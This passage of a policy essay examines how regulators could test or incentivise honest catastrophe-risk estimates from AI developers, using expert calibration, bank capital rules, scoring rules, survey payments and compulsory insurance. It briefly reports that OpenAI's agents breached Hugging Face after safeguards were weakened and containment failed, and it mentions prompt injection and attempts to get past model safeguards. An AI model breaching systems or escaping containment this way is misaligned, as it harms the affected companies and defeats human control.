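*Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) covers 49 studies with 530 experts and 580 calibration questions. About three-quarters of the experts failed the accuracy test at the usual 5% level, so an expert's credentials are weak evidence that their probabilities are reliable.

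They then set the weights using 80% of each study's questions and tested them on the rest. In 42 of the 49 studies, weighting experts by score did better than weighting them equally. They also shuffled the answers among the experts on each panel 1,000 times. The real differences between experts were too large to be luck, except perhaps in about a fifth of the panels.

The advantage came from narrower ranges, not better accuracy. On the questions held back for testing, the equally weighted panels scored slightly better on accuracy, averaging 0.54 compared with 0.43. Colson and Cooke found the same trade-off in an earlier set of 33 studies (*Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, 2017). The trade-off is good for many decisions, but it may not be for required security, since a range that is too narrow can leave out the large losses that the money is meant to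 cover.

Other researchers have found weaker evidence for weighting experts by score. According to Colson and Cooke, Robert Clemen found that it did better in only nine of 14 studies, which could be chance, and Lin and Cheng found a significant advantage in one analysis but not in a larger one. Colson and Cooke argue that those results rely on removing one question at a time, a technique they say is biased against score-based weights. Cooke invented the weighting method, so the favourable results would be more convincing if they came from someone else.

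The studies are clearer about a common mistake in combining experts' estimates, which is to average the ends of their ranges. Suppose one expert expects a loss between $0 and $1 billion and another expects one between $10 billion and $11 billion. Averaging the ends gives $5 billion to $6 billion, a narrow range that both experts reject. Combining their full probability distributions keeps both possibilities. An auditor could check a developer's file for this error without AI expertise.

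AI researchers have begun to use parts of this approach. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) gives experts simple calibration exercises to help them think in probabilities, and has skilled forecasters question the experts' reasons. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) applies Cooke's weights to panels of language models. The weights gave the best balance of accuracy, calibration and robustness, though not the best result on every measure. They helped most when some models were unreliable.

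Those results are encouraging for simulated experts like those in the SaferAI cyberattack models, but they concern questions with known answers. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes calibration against real outcomes as a key unresolved challenge. It adds that human expert groups disagree so much about AI risk that they are an uncertain standard for judging simulated experts. It also notes that ForecastBench, a public test that compares human and AI forecasters, does not yet cover the technical questions most relevant to AI risk.

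### Learning from revisions

Verifiers could compare a developer's early estimates with its later ones, as researchers have done with insurers' reserves. American property and casualty insurers must report how their estimates for the past ten years' claims have changed, so anyone can see whether the first figures were too low. Kathy Petroni used revisions of this kind to show that financially weak insurers underestimated their claims.

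A developer could also re-estimate the risk it ran in each earlier year, using what it has learned since. Suppose it first put the chance of a grid attack in 2027 at 0.067%, then raised that estimate to 0.08%, 0.1% and 0.13% over the next three years. One increase may just reflect new information. But if the first figure was the best estimate available, later revisions should be about as likely to lower it as to raise it. Repeated increases across many scenarios would suggest that the developer's first estimates are regularly too low.

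The test compares successive estimates for the same past year because the risk in later years may really have grown as models improved. It can't catch a developer that understates the risk by the same amount every year, since that developer never has to revise its estimates. Insurers can't do that for long because they eventually have to pay the claims. For AI developers, the test would work best on lawsuits over past incidents, where a settlement or judgment eventually establishes the cost.

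### Adding a margin from past errors

A regulator could correct all estimates by the average error in similar cases, even if nobody can tell which ones are wrong. Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies why large projects go over budget, developed this approach for transport planning. In 2004 he helped write guidance for the British government that compared the budgets of past projects with their final costs. Half of the rail projects overran by more than 40%, and a fifth by more than 57%. A planner who accepts a one-in-five chance of an overrun should therefore add 57% to the budget of a new railway.

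The planner doesn't need to know what will go wrong, so the margin can cover problems nobody has thought of. But the method needs a set of finished, comparable projects, and none exists for AI catastrophes. The nearest substitutes are the studies of bank estimates, which give very different margins. The German banks' understatement was 22% to 29%, but the error on their safest-looking loans was ninefold.

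Even the small difference between 22% and 29% could greatly change how much a developer has to hold. Suppose a developer reports 0.067% for the grid attack. Correcting for a 22% understatement raises this to about 0.085%, and the percentile rule still requires only $2 billion. Correcting for 29% raises it to about 0.094%, which is above the 0.09% threshold, so the developer has to hold $30 billion. Developers would therefore argue over which past errors count as comparable.

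### Common scenarios for every developer

A regulator can also ask every developer to estimate its liability for the same disaster. Banks already have to run some tests of this kind. In one set of stress tests, the Basel Committee requires banks to assume that the three or four companies whose failure would most hurt a particular portfolio all default and that lenders recover nothing, whether or not the bank considers such a loss plausible.

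An AI regulator could ask developers to estimate the damages from the same scenario, such as a two-week blackout affecting five million people, caused by attackers who used the developer's model. If four developers estimated $30 billion to $50 billion and a fifth estimated $6 billion, the regulator could find the assumption responsible, such as a much lower value for a day without electricity. The regulator could also describe an attempted attack and ask each developer for the chance that its safeguards would fail. Developers might have good reasons to give different answers, because their safeguards differ.

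Since all the developers could make the same mistake, the regulator could also include past disasters whose cost it already knows among its questions. The 2017 NotPetya cyberattack, for example, led to an insurance dispute of about $1.4 billion involving the drug maker Merck alone, according to CSIS. Developers would recognise NotPetya and could look up the answer, so less well-known incidents would work better. This test could expose a harm model whose figures are too low, but it can't show how often such attacks will happen.

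### Floors and multipliers

If these tests can't show precisely how wrong an estimate is, a regulator can limit how much the estimate affects the requirement. The Basel Committee's *Calculation of minimum risk-based capital requirements* does this with an "output floor". A bank that uses its own models must also apply standard formulas, and the figure it uses can't be lower than 72.5% of the standard result. In the Committee's example, the bank's models produce a figure of 76 and the standard formulas produce 140, so the bank must use 101.5, which is 72.5% of 140. The Committee's *Transitional arrangements* introduced the floor gradually, starting at 50% in January 2023.

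Suppose a standard formula for AI, based on a model's capabilities and number of users, gave $20 billion. A floor set at 72.5% of that would be $14.5 billion. A developer that honestly estimated its liability at $30 billion would still hold $30 billion, but if it reported $2 billion, it would have to hold $14.5 billion. If holding the money costs 5% a year, underreporting would save the developer $775 million a year, down from $1.4 billion without the floor. Unlike a fixed minimum, the floor would rise as more people used the model. But the floor depends on the standard formula, and an AI regulator would have few past losses to base one on.

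A multiplier like Basel's would do much less. A bank whose exceptions are three times as common as they should be faces an increase of about 25%, which would raise the developer's $2 billion to $2.5 billion. Even tripling the sum would give only $6 billion, far short of the $30 billion attack, which is the next scenario on the list after the $2 billion outage. If a developer badly missed its incident forecasts, a better penalty would be to take away its right to use its own estimate. The Basel Committee does this with trading desks, which have to use the standard formula if they have more than 12 exceptions in a year.

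The Basel Committee doesn't let banks use their own models for operational risk, which covers losses from causes such as fraud, system failures and lawsuits. Of the risks in the Basel rules, operational risk is the most similar to an AI developer's catastrophic liability.

In March 2026, American regulators proposed going further by having the largest banks use a single standardised method instead of the current two calculations, one of which relies on the banks' own models. Jones Day's *U.S. Banking Agencies Propose Sweeping Overhaul Of Capital Framework Part I* (2026) notes that banks could still seek approval to use models for trading risk, where backtesting works. Mondaq's *Basel III Endgame Evolution* (2026) says that standardising operational and market risk is meant to avoid the perceived uncertainty and volatility of model-based methods. If regulators with decades of loss data are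 proposing to rely less on banks' models, an AI regulator with almost no such data has good reason to limit how far a developer's estimate can lower its required security.

### Does skill on small incidents carry over?

Most of these tests assume that someone who estimates frequent events well will also estimate catastrophes well. Cooke and colleagues' results give this assumption some support, because experts who did well on some questions tended to do well on others from the same field. But the researchers could rarely check the experts' answers to the main questions in the studies. Colson and Cooke point out that analysts turn to expert judgment because nobody can observe the quantities those questions ask about.

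The evidence from companies is less encouraging. The Canadian banks' caution in calm markets disappeared in the financial crisis, and the German banks' better models still understated the risk of default. Before it exploded, the Deepwater Horizon rig had gone seven years without an accident that kept a worker off the job. Falls and blowouts require different precautions, so a good record of preventing one is weak evidence of preventing the other.

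The same could be true of AI. A developer might predict very accurately how often its chatbot gives customers a wrong price, but this doesn't test its knowledge of how attackers would take over a power grid. Attempts to get past the safeguards on hacking are more relevant because they are a step towards the catastrophe. A regulator should therefore treat a good forecasting record as a reason to trust only the parts of the estimate that it tests.

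Forecasting skill also doesn't guarantee honesty. A developer that knows which questions the regulator can check has an incentive to answer those carefully and bias the rest in its own favor. An excellent record could then make a low catastrophe estimate look more credible than it should. A record of bad forecasts is more informative, because a developer that can't predict its own frequent incidents probably can't estimate the rare ones either.

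### What an incident database could supply

Many of these tests need more data than any single developer has. CSIS proposes a national AI incident database at the standards agency NIST, with voluntary and mandatory parts. The voluntary part would copy the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run since 1976. That system removes identifying details from reports and gives the people who file them some protection from enforcement. As a result, pilots and air traffic controllers report tens of thousands of near misses a year.

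The mandatory part would cover severe incidents in healthcare and critical infrastructure, and would probably need a new law. CSIS wants that law to protect the reports from lawsuits and public records requests. Illinois already has a narrower duty under a law signed in July 2026, which requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.

Schwarcz and Wolff use the history of cyber insurance to argue for compulsory reporting. Most early policies covered little except breaches of personal data, because state laws required companies to report those, which gave insurers some figures. Companies kept most other attacks quiet to protect their reputations and avoid lawsuits. Even insurers' own records often didn't show which safeguards had been in place, partly because lawyers didn't want this written down. An AI database should therefore record the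 safeguards as well as the harm.

The regulator could use the database to write calibration questions, since it would know the number of incidents of each type before publishing the totals. The data could also help analysts estimate how often near misses turn into real harm, and provide some of the evidence for a standard formula for required security.

But the regulator can't use reports without names to check whether a particular developer's forecasts were accurate. It would need to know who filed each report, even if the public never did. Voluntary reports are also a poor measure of frequency, because the total can rise when companies become more willing to report. To calculate a rate, the regulator would also need to know how much people had used each system. And some incidents would never appear in either part. Schwarcz and Wolff note that if criminals use a model to write malicious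 software, the victim may never learn that AI was involved.

CSIS argues that AI incidents are safer to share than software vulnerabilities, because learning that a system approved a fraudulent invoice doesn't help an attacker. This is reasonable for everyday errors, but a report on how someone got past the safeguards against building a biological weapon could help others do the same. A regulator could therefore share less about the near misses that are most useful for understanding catastrophes.

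## Payment rules meant to make honest reporting pay

A regulator that can't test a developer's catastrophe estimate could instead try to set charges so that the developer pays least when it reports honestly. Economists have designed several payment rules for this purpose. Most charge a firm more when events turn out worse than it predicted, which can work well for rainstorms or repair bills. But after a catastrophe, the developer may have no money left to pay the charge.

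### Charging for bad forecasts

A scoring rule is a formula that pays or charges a forecaster based on the probability she stated and the outcome. Meteorologists have used the quadratic version to grade weather forecasts since the 1950s. Under this rule, a forecaster who states a probability *q* pays *k(1 − q)²* if the event happens and *kq²* if it doesn't, where *k* is a sum of money that sets the stakes. If *k* is $100 and she believes there is a 30% chance of rain, saying 30% costs her $21 on average, saying 20% costs $22 and saying 10% costs $25, so she does best by saying what she believes.

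An AI developer also has to pay for the financial security that its own estimate requires. Suppose its safety fund must equal its declared probability of the grid attack, *q*, times the $30 billion loss. An honest developer reports 0.2% and holds $60 million, which is much less than under the percentile rule because this rule covers only the expected loss from a single scenario. If holding money costs 5% a year, the fund costs *cq* a year, where *c* is 5% of $30 billion, or $1.5 billion. The honest developer therefore pays $3 million a year.

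With a quadratic charge added, and a true probability *p*, the developer's expected cost is

*cq + k[p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²]*

This is lowest when *q = p − c/(2k)*. The developer therefore always underreports the probability, but by less as *k* rises. For it to underreport by no more than 10%, and so report at least 0.18%, *c/(2k)* can't exceed 0.0002, which requires a *k* of at least $3.75 trillion. At that level, the developer would pay about $12 million in a year without an attack and nearly $3.75 trillion after one.

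This sum is far out of proportion to the lie it prevents, which saves the developer only $300,000 a year. The charge has to be so large because the quadratic rule barely distinguishes between two very small probabilities. Reporting 0.18% instead of 0.2% raises the expected charge by only 0.0002² times *k*, or one 25-millionth of *k*.

A logarithmic rule is more sensitive to small probabilities. The developer pays *−k ln q* if the attack happens and *−k ln(1 − q)* if it doesn't, so the charge after an attack keeps growing as *q* approaches zero. Keeping the shading to 10% under this rule requires *k = c·q(1 − q)/(p − q)*, which is about $13.5 billion. The charge after an attack is then 6.3 times *k*, or about $85 billion.

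Even the smaller charge, $85 billion, is almost three times the $30 billion loss. A developer with $20 billion can't fully pay the victims, so it has no reason to care about the added charge, and the judgment-proof problem returns. The charge could even hurt the victims, because the regulator would compete with them for the developer's remaining money unless the law gave the victims priority.

The percentile rule makes the problem far worse. A developer that reports just under 0.09% instead of 0.2% saves $1.4 billion a year. A logarithmic charge large enough to cancel that saving would come to almost $20 trillion after an attack.

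### Naming a maximum loss

Regulators can also penalise a firm based on its actual losses, without asking it for a probability. In *Capital Requirements for Market Risk* (1995), the Federal Reserve Board asked for comments on such a plan, called the pre-commitment approach. Before each period of perhaps three or six months, a bank would name the largest trading loss it intended to risk. That figure would be its required capital for trading, and the bank would face a penalty if it lost more. The penalty could be a fine, a higher capital requirement or limits on trading, and it would grow with the excess loss.

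A bank that expects to survive weighs the cost of tying up more capital against the risk of a penalty if its figure is too low. If each dollar of capital costs *r* a year and the fine is *f* dollars for each dollar of excess loss, the bank does best to raise its figure until the chance of a loss above it falls to *r/f*. The regulator can therefore set the percentile through the fine, and the bank uses everything it knows to estimate the loss at that percentile.

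To imitate the 99.9th-percentile rule for an AI developer with a 5% annual holding cost, the fine would have to be $50 per dollar of loss above the commitment, because 5% divided by 50 is 0.1%, the chance of a loss above that percentile. In the example with three scenarios, the chance of a loss above $2 billion is 0.21%, so each extra dollar committed between $2 billion and $30 billion saves 10.5 cents in expected fines and costs 5 cents a year. Above $30 billion, each extra dollar still costs 5 cents but saves only half a cent. A developer that could pay any fine would therefore commit $30 billion, the amount the percentile rule requires.

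The developer with $20 billion would commit only $2 billion. It would commit that much because a computer outage followed by a fine of $50 per dollar would bankrupt it. Covering the grid attack as well would cost another $1.4 billion a year, but the developer can lose at most its $20 billion in an attack, which averages out to $40 million a year. Pre-commitment therefore produces the same low figure as shading, even though the developer hasn't lied.

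The plan's designers knew about this weakness. Kupiec and O'Brien (1997), in *The Pre-Commitment Approach*, built a model in which the regulator can't collect the fine from an insolvent bank. They simulated 12 invented banks that differed only in the loans they could make. Deposit insurance encourages these banks to gamble, because the insurer bears the worst losses. Without any capital rules, the insurance subsidy was worth 69 to the banks in the model's units. A fine of $1 per dollar of excess loss cut it to about 21, a $2 fine to about 11, and a $3 fine to about 10.

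A modest fine therefore achieved most of what any fine could, and raising it further added little. A minority of the banks kept large subsidies however high the fine was. These banks had few good loans to make and many insured deposits to take risks with, and Kupiec and O'Brien concluded that they would need more direct regulation. They also suggested setting lower fines for banks with more equity and moving banks with too little equity to a different system. For AI, that would mean allowing pre-commitment only for developers that could survive the fine, but no developer could survive a fine of $50 for each dollar of epidemic losses above its commitment.

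The fine may not deter managers, even at a rich company. Daripa and Varotto (1998), in *Value at Risk and Precommitment*, point out that shareholders pay it while managers take the risks. If managers care only about money, shareholders can write contracts that make them careful. A manager who also wants to become a star may still gamble, because a big win would make his reputation and the most he can lose is his job. Shareholders could control him more tightly, but only by giving up some profit.

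Daripa and Varotto's remedy is to put a bank under fixed capital rules for some time after its losses exceed its commitment. Managers who value their freedom and expect to stay then have something to lose. This would do little to encourage honest reporting about the risk of a grid attack, since most managers would leave long before one happened. It might work for smaller losses that happen every few years.

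Governments may also be reluctant to collect penalties. The Federal Reserve Board wanted to be able to suspend them during extreme market instability so that banks could keep trading. It asked whether the prospect of a waiver would weaken the incentive the penalties created. An AI developer whose systems run hospitals and payment networks could reasonably expect similar leniency after a disaster.

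### The banks' trial

Ten large American, Japanese and Swiss banks tried pre-commitment for four quarters, starting in October 1996. Their report, presented in *Pilot Exercise* (Considine 1998), concludes that the approach is a viable alternative to the existing rules based on banks' own models.

The results don't support that conclusion. All ten banks made a trading profit in every quarter, so none of the 40 commitments was tested. One bank's profit was always more than five times the loss it had named. The banks also counted brokerage fees and dealers' margins as trading income, which made a reported loss less likely. They acknowledged that markets had been generally favourable.

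The banks also faced no fines in the trial. They assumed that the only penalty would be disclosing that they had lost more than they had committed, and argued that a real scheme should use the same penalty. The trial therefore didn't test the size of the penalty, which is central to the theory and most needed testing.

The trial suggests that weak penalties lead to low figures. The banks' commitments were generally well below the capital they expected to need under the rules based on their own models. The banks took this as evidence that those rules demanded too much capital. They may be right, but low commitments would also be expected if the penalty for exceeding them was small. Considine, who ran the association that organised the trial, gave a different impression after the first quarter. According to American Banker's *Precommitment System For Market-Risk Capital Said to Succeed*, she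 said the banks had been conservative because they didn't want their peers or main regulator to know that they had used up their capital.

### Offering a menu of contracts

Ofgem, the energy regulator for Great Britain, has much more experience of paying companies to forecast honestly. It limits what local electricity networks can charge, based partly on what they expect to spend. The companies know their own costs best and gain from a high forecast, whereas an AI developer gains from a low estimate of its liability. In 2004 Ofgem began offering the companies a menu of contracts, later called the Information Quality Incentive. The idea comes from the economists Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole, who showed that a regulator can learn a firm's private information from which contract the firm chooses.

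The company's forecast selects its contract. A low forecast brings a bonus and lets the company keep a larger share of any savings, but it also bears a larger share of any overspending. A high forecast brings a larger allowance, a smaller share of savings and sometimes a penalty. At the end of the period, the company's reward is

*(allowed spending − actual spending) × company's share + bonus or penalty*

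The table uses the 2010 to 2015 terms from Frontier Economics' *Using EDB AMP forecasts under a DPP framework* (2014). All figures are scaled so that Ofgem's estimate of necessary spending equals 100.

| Actual spending | Reward if the company forecast 100 | Reward if it forecast 110 | Reward if it forecast 120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.50 | 2.25 | 1.50 |
| 110 | −2.50 | −2.25 | −2.50 |
| 120 | −7.50 | −6.75 | −6.50 |

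In each row, the company does best when its forecast matches what it spent. In each column, it does better by spending less, so it still has a reason to save money.

Companies' forecasts moved closer to Ofgem's. For the period that began in 2005, their investment forecasts were up to 35% above Ofgem's. For the next period, the biggest gap was about 12%, and two companies forecast less than Ofgem did. The menu may not explain all of the change, because the later forecasts covered more types of spending and both sides had gained experience.

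Companies continued to spend less than Ofgem allowed, by as much as 18% in the first period. They may have become more efficient, or their forecasts may still have been too high. CEPA's *Review of the RIIO Framework and RIIO-1 Performance* (2018), written by consultants for Ofgem, found that most networks expected to underspend again under the next set of price controls. The consultants attributed this partly to real improvements, but also to luck and to allowances Ofgem had set too high. They thought companies were more likely to gain than lose from such arrangements because companies knew more than the regulator.

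Frontier Economics, an adviser to New Zealand's electricity networks, recommended a menu for them but still identified several weaknesses in the approach. A company could submit a high first forecast to push up Ofgem's estimate, then choose its best contract in the final round. The rewards for honest forecasting were also small, since a company that expected to spend 100 but forecast 110 gave up only 0.25. And a company unsure whether it would spend 100 or 120 might forecast 120 to reduce its worst possible loss at little cost.

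The details were also open to legal challenge. According to Oxera's *Electricity distribution*, Britain's competition authority partly upheld an appeal by British Gas against an adjustment to the scheme's rewards and penalties. The ruling cut the networks' permitted revenue by about £105 million. Ofgem's *business plans and totex incentive workshop* (2018) considered a simpler version that companies' forecasts would influence less. More recent price controls, including those in Ofgem's *RIIO 3 Final Determinations overview* (2025), instead use a Business Plan Incentive, under which Ofgem checks whether a company's plan meets minimum requirements and then judges its costs and quality.

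A more basic problem with a menu for AI is that a developer's bill for catastrophes will be zero in almost every year, so the developer would nearly always do best by choosing the contract for a low-risk firm. Ofgem, by contrast, learns what every company spent within a few years, and the company is still there to receive its reward or pay its penalty. A menu could still be useful for frequent costs, such as claims over everyday failures. In that case, the regulator should settle its own estimate before it sees the developer's, so that a low first offer can't influence it.

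### Paying experts to answer honestly

The timing problem disappears if the payment depends on other people's answers rather than on whether a disaster happens. Trout's *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) proposes a compulsory government scheme based on this principle, the AI Disaster Insurance Program. Any developer that uses more than a set amount of computing power to train a model would pay a fee for each training run, and the government would cover disasters that private insurers can't. A government agency would estimate the harm in each disaster scenario, and a regular survey of experts, including the developers, would provide the probabilities.

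The survey would use the Bayesian Truth Serum, a method of paying respondents that Drazen Prelec published in 2004. Each respondent gives an answer and predicts how many others will give each answer. The main payment goes to answers that turn out to be more common than respondents predicted, according to the formula

*score = ln(actual share ÷ average predicted share)*

Suppose 100 experts say whether a model has more or less than a 0.1% yearly chance of causing a grid attack. Sixty say "more" and predict that 50% of the experts will agree with them. The other 40 say "less" and predict that only 33% will say "more". Prelec's formula takes the geometric mean of these predictions, which is 42.5% for "more" and 56.1% for "less".

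| Answer | Actual share | Average predicted share | Score | Payment at $100,000 a point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 0.1% | 60% | 42.5% | 0.345 | $34,500 |
| Less than 0.1% | 40% | 56.1% | −0.338 | −$33,800 |

A second payment rewards accurate predictions. If it has the same weight as the first, experts who predicted 50% lose about $2,000 and those who predicted 33% lose about $14,800.

A minority answer can also earn money, as "more" would if 20% of the experts gave it when the average prediction was 10%. Honesty pays because people reasonably treat their own opinion as a clue to what others think. Suppose the experts know beforehand that the evidence will lead either 60% or 20% of them to answer "more", and that both cases are equally likely. An expert whose own evidence points to "more" then thinks there is a 75% chance that the share is 60%. If everyone else is honest, she earns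 about $11,000 on average from the main payment by answering "more" and loses about $19,400 on average by answering "less".

The incentive to report honestly depends on the other experts being honest. An expert who expected most of them to say "less" whatever they believed might do better by saying "less" too. The payments also don't correct an error that all the experts share.

### Developers in the survey

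Developers have a reason to lie that independent experts don't, because a lower estimate reduces the fee they pay. Suppose the fee equals the respondents' average probability times the $30 billion loss. A developer that is one of 100 respondents would cut its own fee by about $400,000 by reporting 0.067% instead of its true estimate of 0.2%. In the example, lying costs a respondent about 0.3 points on average, or $30,000, so the developer would lie.

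Trout suggests several safeguards. The government could raise the payments dramatically. In this case, it would have to pay about $1.3 million per point for the expected penalty to outweigh the developer's saving. It could also exclude a developer's answer when calculating that developer's own fee, so that a low answer would help only its rivals. Independent experts should greatly outnumber developers, so that every respondent has reason to expect honest answers from the others.

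Developers could still agree to give low answers to reduce one another's fees. Trout would fine collusion heavily and pay modest rewards to whistleblowers. If the developers couldn't enforce the agreement, each would do better by breaking it, because it would earn more from the survey by answering honestly and would raise only its competitors' fees. Trout would also bar respondents from surveying experts shortly before the official survey, since the method relies on respondents predicting from their own information.

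To get developers to take part, Trout would require them to answer the latest survey before training a large new model, and would offer a small discount for answering several in a row. He argues that the survey would be cheaper than government inspections and would let developers reveal how risky their systems are without handing over sensitive details. The scheme would spend some of the fees on safety research, adding more public money to projects that many developers contribute to.

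Leaving out a developer's answer has a serious drawback, because the developer knows the most about its own safeguards and other respondents would have to judge them from outside. Trout's sample question covers only the chance of disaster from an AI trained with a given amount of computing power. A fee based on that question would be the same for a careful developer and a careless one that used equal computing power. Asking about each developer separately would fix this, but respondents would then need the kind of access that auditors need.

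Experiments offer some support for the payment method. In 2013, Ray Weaver and Prelec asked people which brand names and scientific terms they recognised, and included some that didn't exist. People paid by the Truth Serum formula claimed to recognise fewer fake ones than comparison groups did, even when they had a competing incentive to exaggerate. But recognising a brand is much easier than estimating a one-in-500 chance of disaster, and the participants had far less to gain from lying than an AI developer would. Trout says the available studies fit the theory but more tests are needed.

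### Collecting the money before a disaster

An ordinary scoring rule could still work if the regulator made the developer deposit the charge in advance. The logarithmic rule would require a deposit of about $85 billion, which would cost $4.3 billion a year at 5%. Holding the full $30 billion for victims would cost only $1.5 billion a year. A regulator that can demand the larger deposit should demand the $30 billion instead, because it would then not need to rely on the developer's estimate.

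Cheaper security would also make scoring far more practical, because developers would gain less from shading. If the holding cost fell from 5% to 0.1% a year, the logarithmic charge needed to limit shading to 10% would fall from $85 billion to $1.7 billion, which a large developer could deposit. Letting developers keep the interest on their funds would reduce the holding cost, but probably not to 0.1% for a company that would otherwise spend the money on chips.

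Regulators could also score only the parts of the estimate they can check within a year. Suppose an independent team makes 1,000 attempts to get past the safeguards, the true success rate is 10%, as in the grid example, and the developer pays a quadratic charge on each attempt. To keep the developer from reporting less than 9%, the weight on each attempt would have to be $1.5 million. The charges would total about $135 million a year. Regulators could return most of that as a fixed rebate, which wouldn't weaken the incentive because it wouldn't depend on the forecast.

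The developer would still be solvent when the charge came due, whereas it might not be after a grid attack. But it could still skew the other two figures behind the 0.2%, because nobody can score them this way.

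## Insurers and investors who lose money if the estimate is wrong

Nobody can measure the accuracy of the developer's guess about how often serious groups attack power grids, but a regulator can require the developer to find outsiders who will risk money on it. An insurer does this by covering losses from a grid attack, and investors do it by buying a bond that loses its value after a disaster. In both cases, the price these outsiders set replaces the developer's own figure.

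### From application to premium

The developer applies for cover, describing its models, safeguards, customers and past incidents. The insurer then inspects them, using its own engineers or the kind of specialists an auditor would hire. Weil expects insurers to base the premium on what they can observe before any loss, such as the computing power used in training, safety test results and how widely customers use the model. They would charge more where the evidence was unclear, so a developer could save money by making its systems easier to examine.

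An insurer can also make the developer pay the first part of any loss, require particular safeguards, and refuse a claim if the developer broke the policy's terms. Trout suggests that insurers could require protection against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in the material a model reads.

Weil doesn't think the speed of change in AI rules out insurance. A policy would last a year and cover the whole company. The insurer would reassess the risk if there was a major change, such as training a more advanced model, releasing a model for anyone to download, or discovering abilities beyond those the insurer had evaluated. The existing policy would cover ordinary updates.

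A developer that shades its estimate now has to convince someone who would lose money by believing it. But the insurer cares only about losses it has agreed to cover. In the example with three scenarios, its expected loss depends on the policy limit:

| Policy limit | Computer outage | Grid attack | Epidemic | Total expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2 billion | $40 million | $4 million | $0.2 million | $44.2 million |
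| $30 billion | $40 million | $60 million | $3 million | $103 million |

If the developer reports 0.067% for the grid attack when the true figure is 0.2%, believing the report would cost the insurer an average of $40 million a year under the larger policy, but only $2.7 million under the smaller one. A $5 million investigation would clearly be worth buying for the larger policy but hard to justify for the smaller one.

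The insurer with the $2 billion policy also has no reason to object if the low estimate cuts the required cover from $30 billion to $2 billion, because it can't lose more than $2 billion either way. If the amount of cover depends on the developer's estimate, the insurer will check the price of the policy but not whether the policy is big enough, so the regulator has to set the amount itself.

### Weil's case for compulsory insurance

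Weil wants insurers to do the checking that most current proposals assign to paid verifiers. An insurer loses money on claims if it charges too little and loses the customer if it charges too much. Underwriters Laboratories began in 1894 with the backing of fire insurers, who needed honest assessments because they paid when buildings burned. American car insurers similarly fund an institute that rates how well cars avoid hitting pedestrians.

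Under Weil's plan, the government would set the minimum cover and check that insurers could pay claims. He argues that neither task requires officials to judge which AI models are safe. A legislature could set the minimum once for the whole industry, as one did for nuclear power.

Compulsory insurance also probably won't work unless the law makes developers liable, as the Institute for Law & AI warns in its comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models* (2025). A liability insurer pays only what its customer owes. If victims of the grid attack had a one-in-ten chance of winning in court, the insurer's expected loss would be a tenth of what it would be if they always won. The attack would be just as likely, so the premium would be a poor measure of the danger.

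Weil concedes that insurers won't price the most extreme risks properly. Insurers have limited assets too. An insurer with $10 billion that covered the $30 billion grid attack could lose only $10 billion, so its expected loss would be $20 million a year instead of $60 million. Rules on insurers' capital can prevent this for the grid attack, but no insurer could hold enough capital for the epidemic. For losses that large, Weil says, an insurer has no more at stake than a paid auditor.

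He would therefore require insurers to disclose their risk assessments and make them liable for false ones, while keeping public oversight of the risks that premiums don't reflect. Disclosure would give the regulator a second estimate from someone who had inspected the developer. Liability would work better for factual claims than for probabilities. A regulator could prove that an insurer had left out a failed safety test, but would struggle to prove that a probability of 0.067% was false. The regulator would also have to impose the penalty before a catastrophe, because the insurer might be bankrupt afterwards.

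Weil adds that precautions against insurable losses also reduce the uninsurable ones. His example is from July 2026, when OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The breach involved weakened safeguards and a failure to contain the agents, both of which could also contribute to a much worse disaster. The argument is convincing for cyberattacks and models that escape control, but weaker for the epidemic, because stopping computer outages does little to stop someone from building a biological weapon.

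### When insurers make firms safer

Insurance can also make a firm less careful because somebody else pays for its accidents, which economists call moral hazard. Trout's *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* finds that insurers can more than offset this if firms were taking too little care to begin with and the insurer has enough at stake to intervene.

Studies of pollution insurance fit this pattern. Insurance for small, frequent pollution seems to have reduced harm slightly at best and sometimes increased it, whereas insurance for oil spills and leaking storage tanks seems to have reduced harm. People in the industry told Trout that insurers give far more attention to policies with limits above roughly $100 million. He also finds that specialist insurers and mutuals (insurers owned by their customers) tend to prevent losses best.

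Insurers do worse when harm takes decades to appear, as it did with asbestos. By then the insured company may have closed, and the underwriter who set the price may have left. Copies of a downloadable model could create a similar problem by causing harm years after release.

The best evidence that having money at stake improves an estimate comes from nuclear power. In the 1970s, according to Trout, insurers expected a serious incident about once in 400 reactor-years, which turned out to be the right order of magnitude. The latest government report at the time gave a figure of once in 20,000 reactor-years. This is only one comparison, though, and insurers are biased toward high estimates, which help justify high premiums. That bias is useful for checking a developer, whose own bias is toward low estimates.

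Cyber insurance gives weaker support. In 2017, the NotPetya attack cost insurers about $3 billion and WannaCry about $60 million, yet cyber insurers' losses that year came to only 32.4% of premiums. They charged enough overall, but that doesn't show they charged each customer the right amount. They also kept losses down by excluding many catastrophes from their policies.

Trout concludes that an AI insurance mandate should apply only to the few most advanced developers and only to specified catastrophes. He recommends coverage limits of about $2 billion or more and says insurers shouldn't be able to exclude attacks on infrastructure or harm from biological weapons. He thinks a mandate that covered many companies for about $100 million each and allowed exclusions would achieve little. By the figures in the table, however, even a $2 billion limit would give an insurer little reason to study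 the grid attack.

Trout expects, from conversations with insurers, that they would charge 6% to 10% of the policy limit for a few hundred million dollars of cover and wouldn't offer much more than $500 million. He would therefore encourage developers to form a mutual insurer. If developers didn't form one, the government could require insurers to cover them through a joint pool.

In a mutual, an insurer owned by the developers it covers, each developer would still gain by understating its own risk. But it would also help pay for losses that other members had understated, so it would have a reason to challenge their estimates, as well as the expertise to do so. All the members would benefit from an assumption that lowered the whole industry's estimate, however, so the regulator shouldn't let the mutual decide how much cover is enough.

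### Why captive insurers defeat the check

A captive insurer, which is owned by the developer it insures, may look like an outside insurer on paper. Suppose it charges the developer $6 million a year for cover with an expected cost of $60 million. The captive loses $54 million a year on average, but the developer saves the same amount on premiums. The two cancel out for the developer's owners, so they have no reason to correct the price.

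Trout would bar pure captives, which insure only their parent company, from satisfying the mandate. They have no other customers to reassure, so a poor financial rating does them little damage. They also do nothing to counter a founder's overconfidence or the pressure to release models before competitors do. Google and Microsoft already have captives, so the largest developers could use them immediately if the mandate allowed it, while smaller ones would have to find expensive outside cover.

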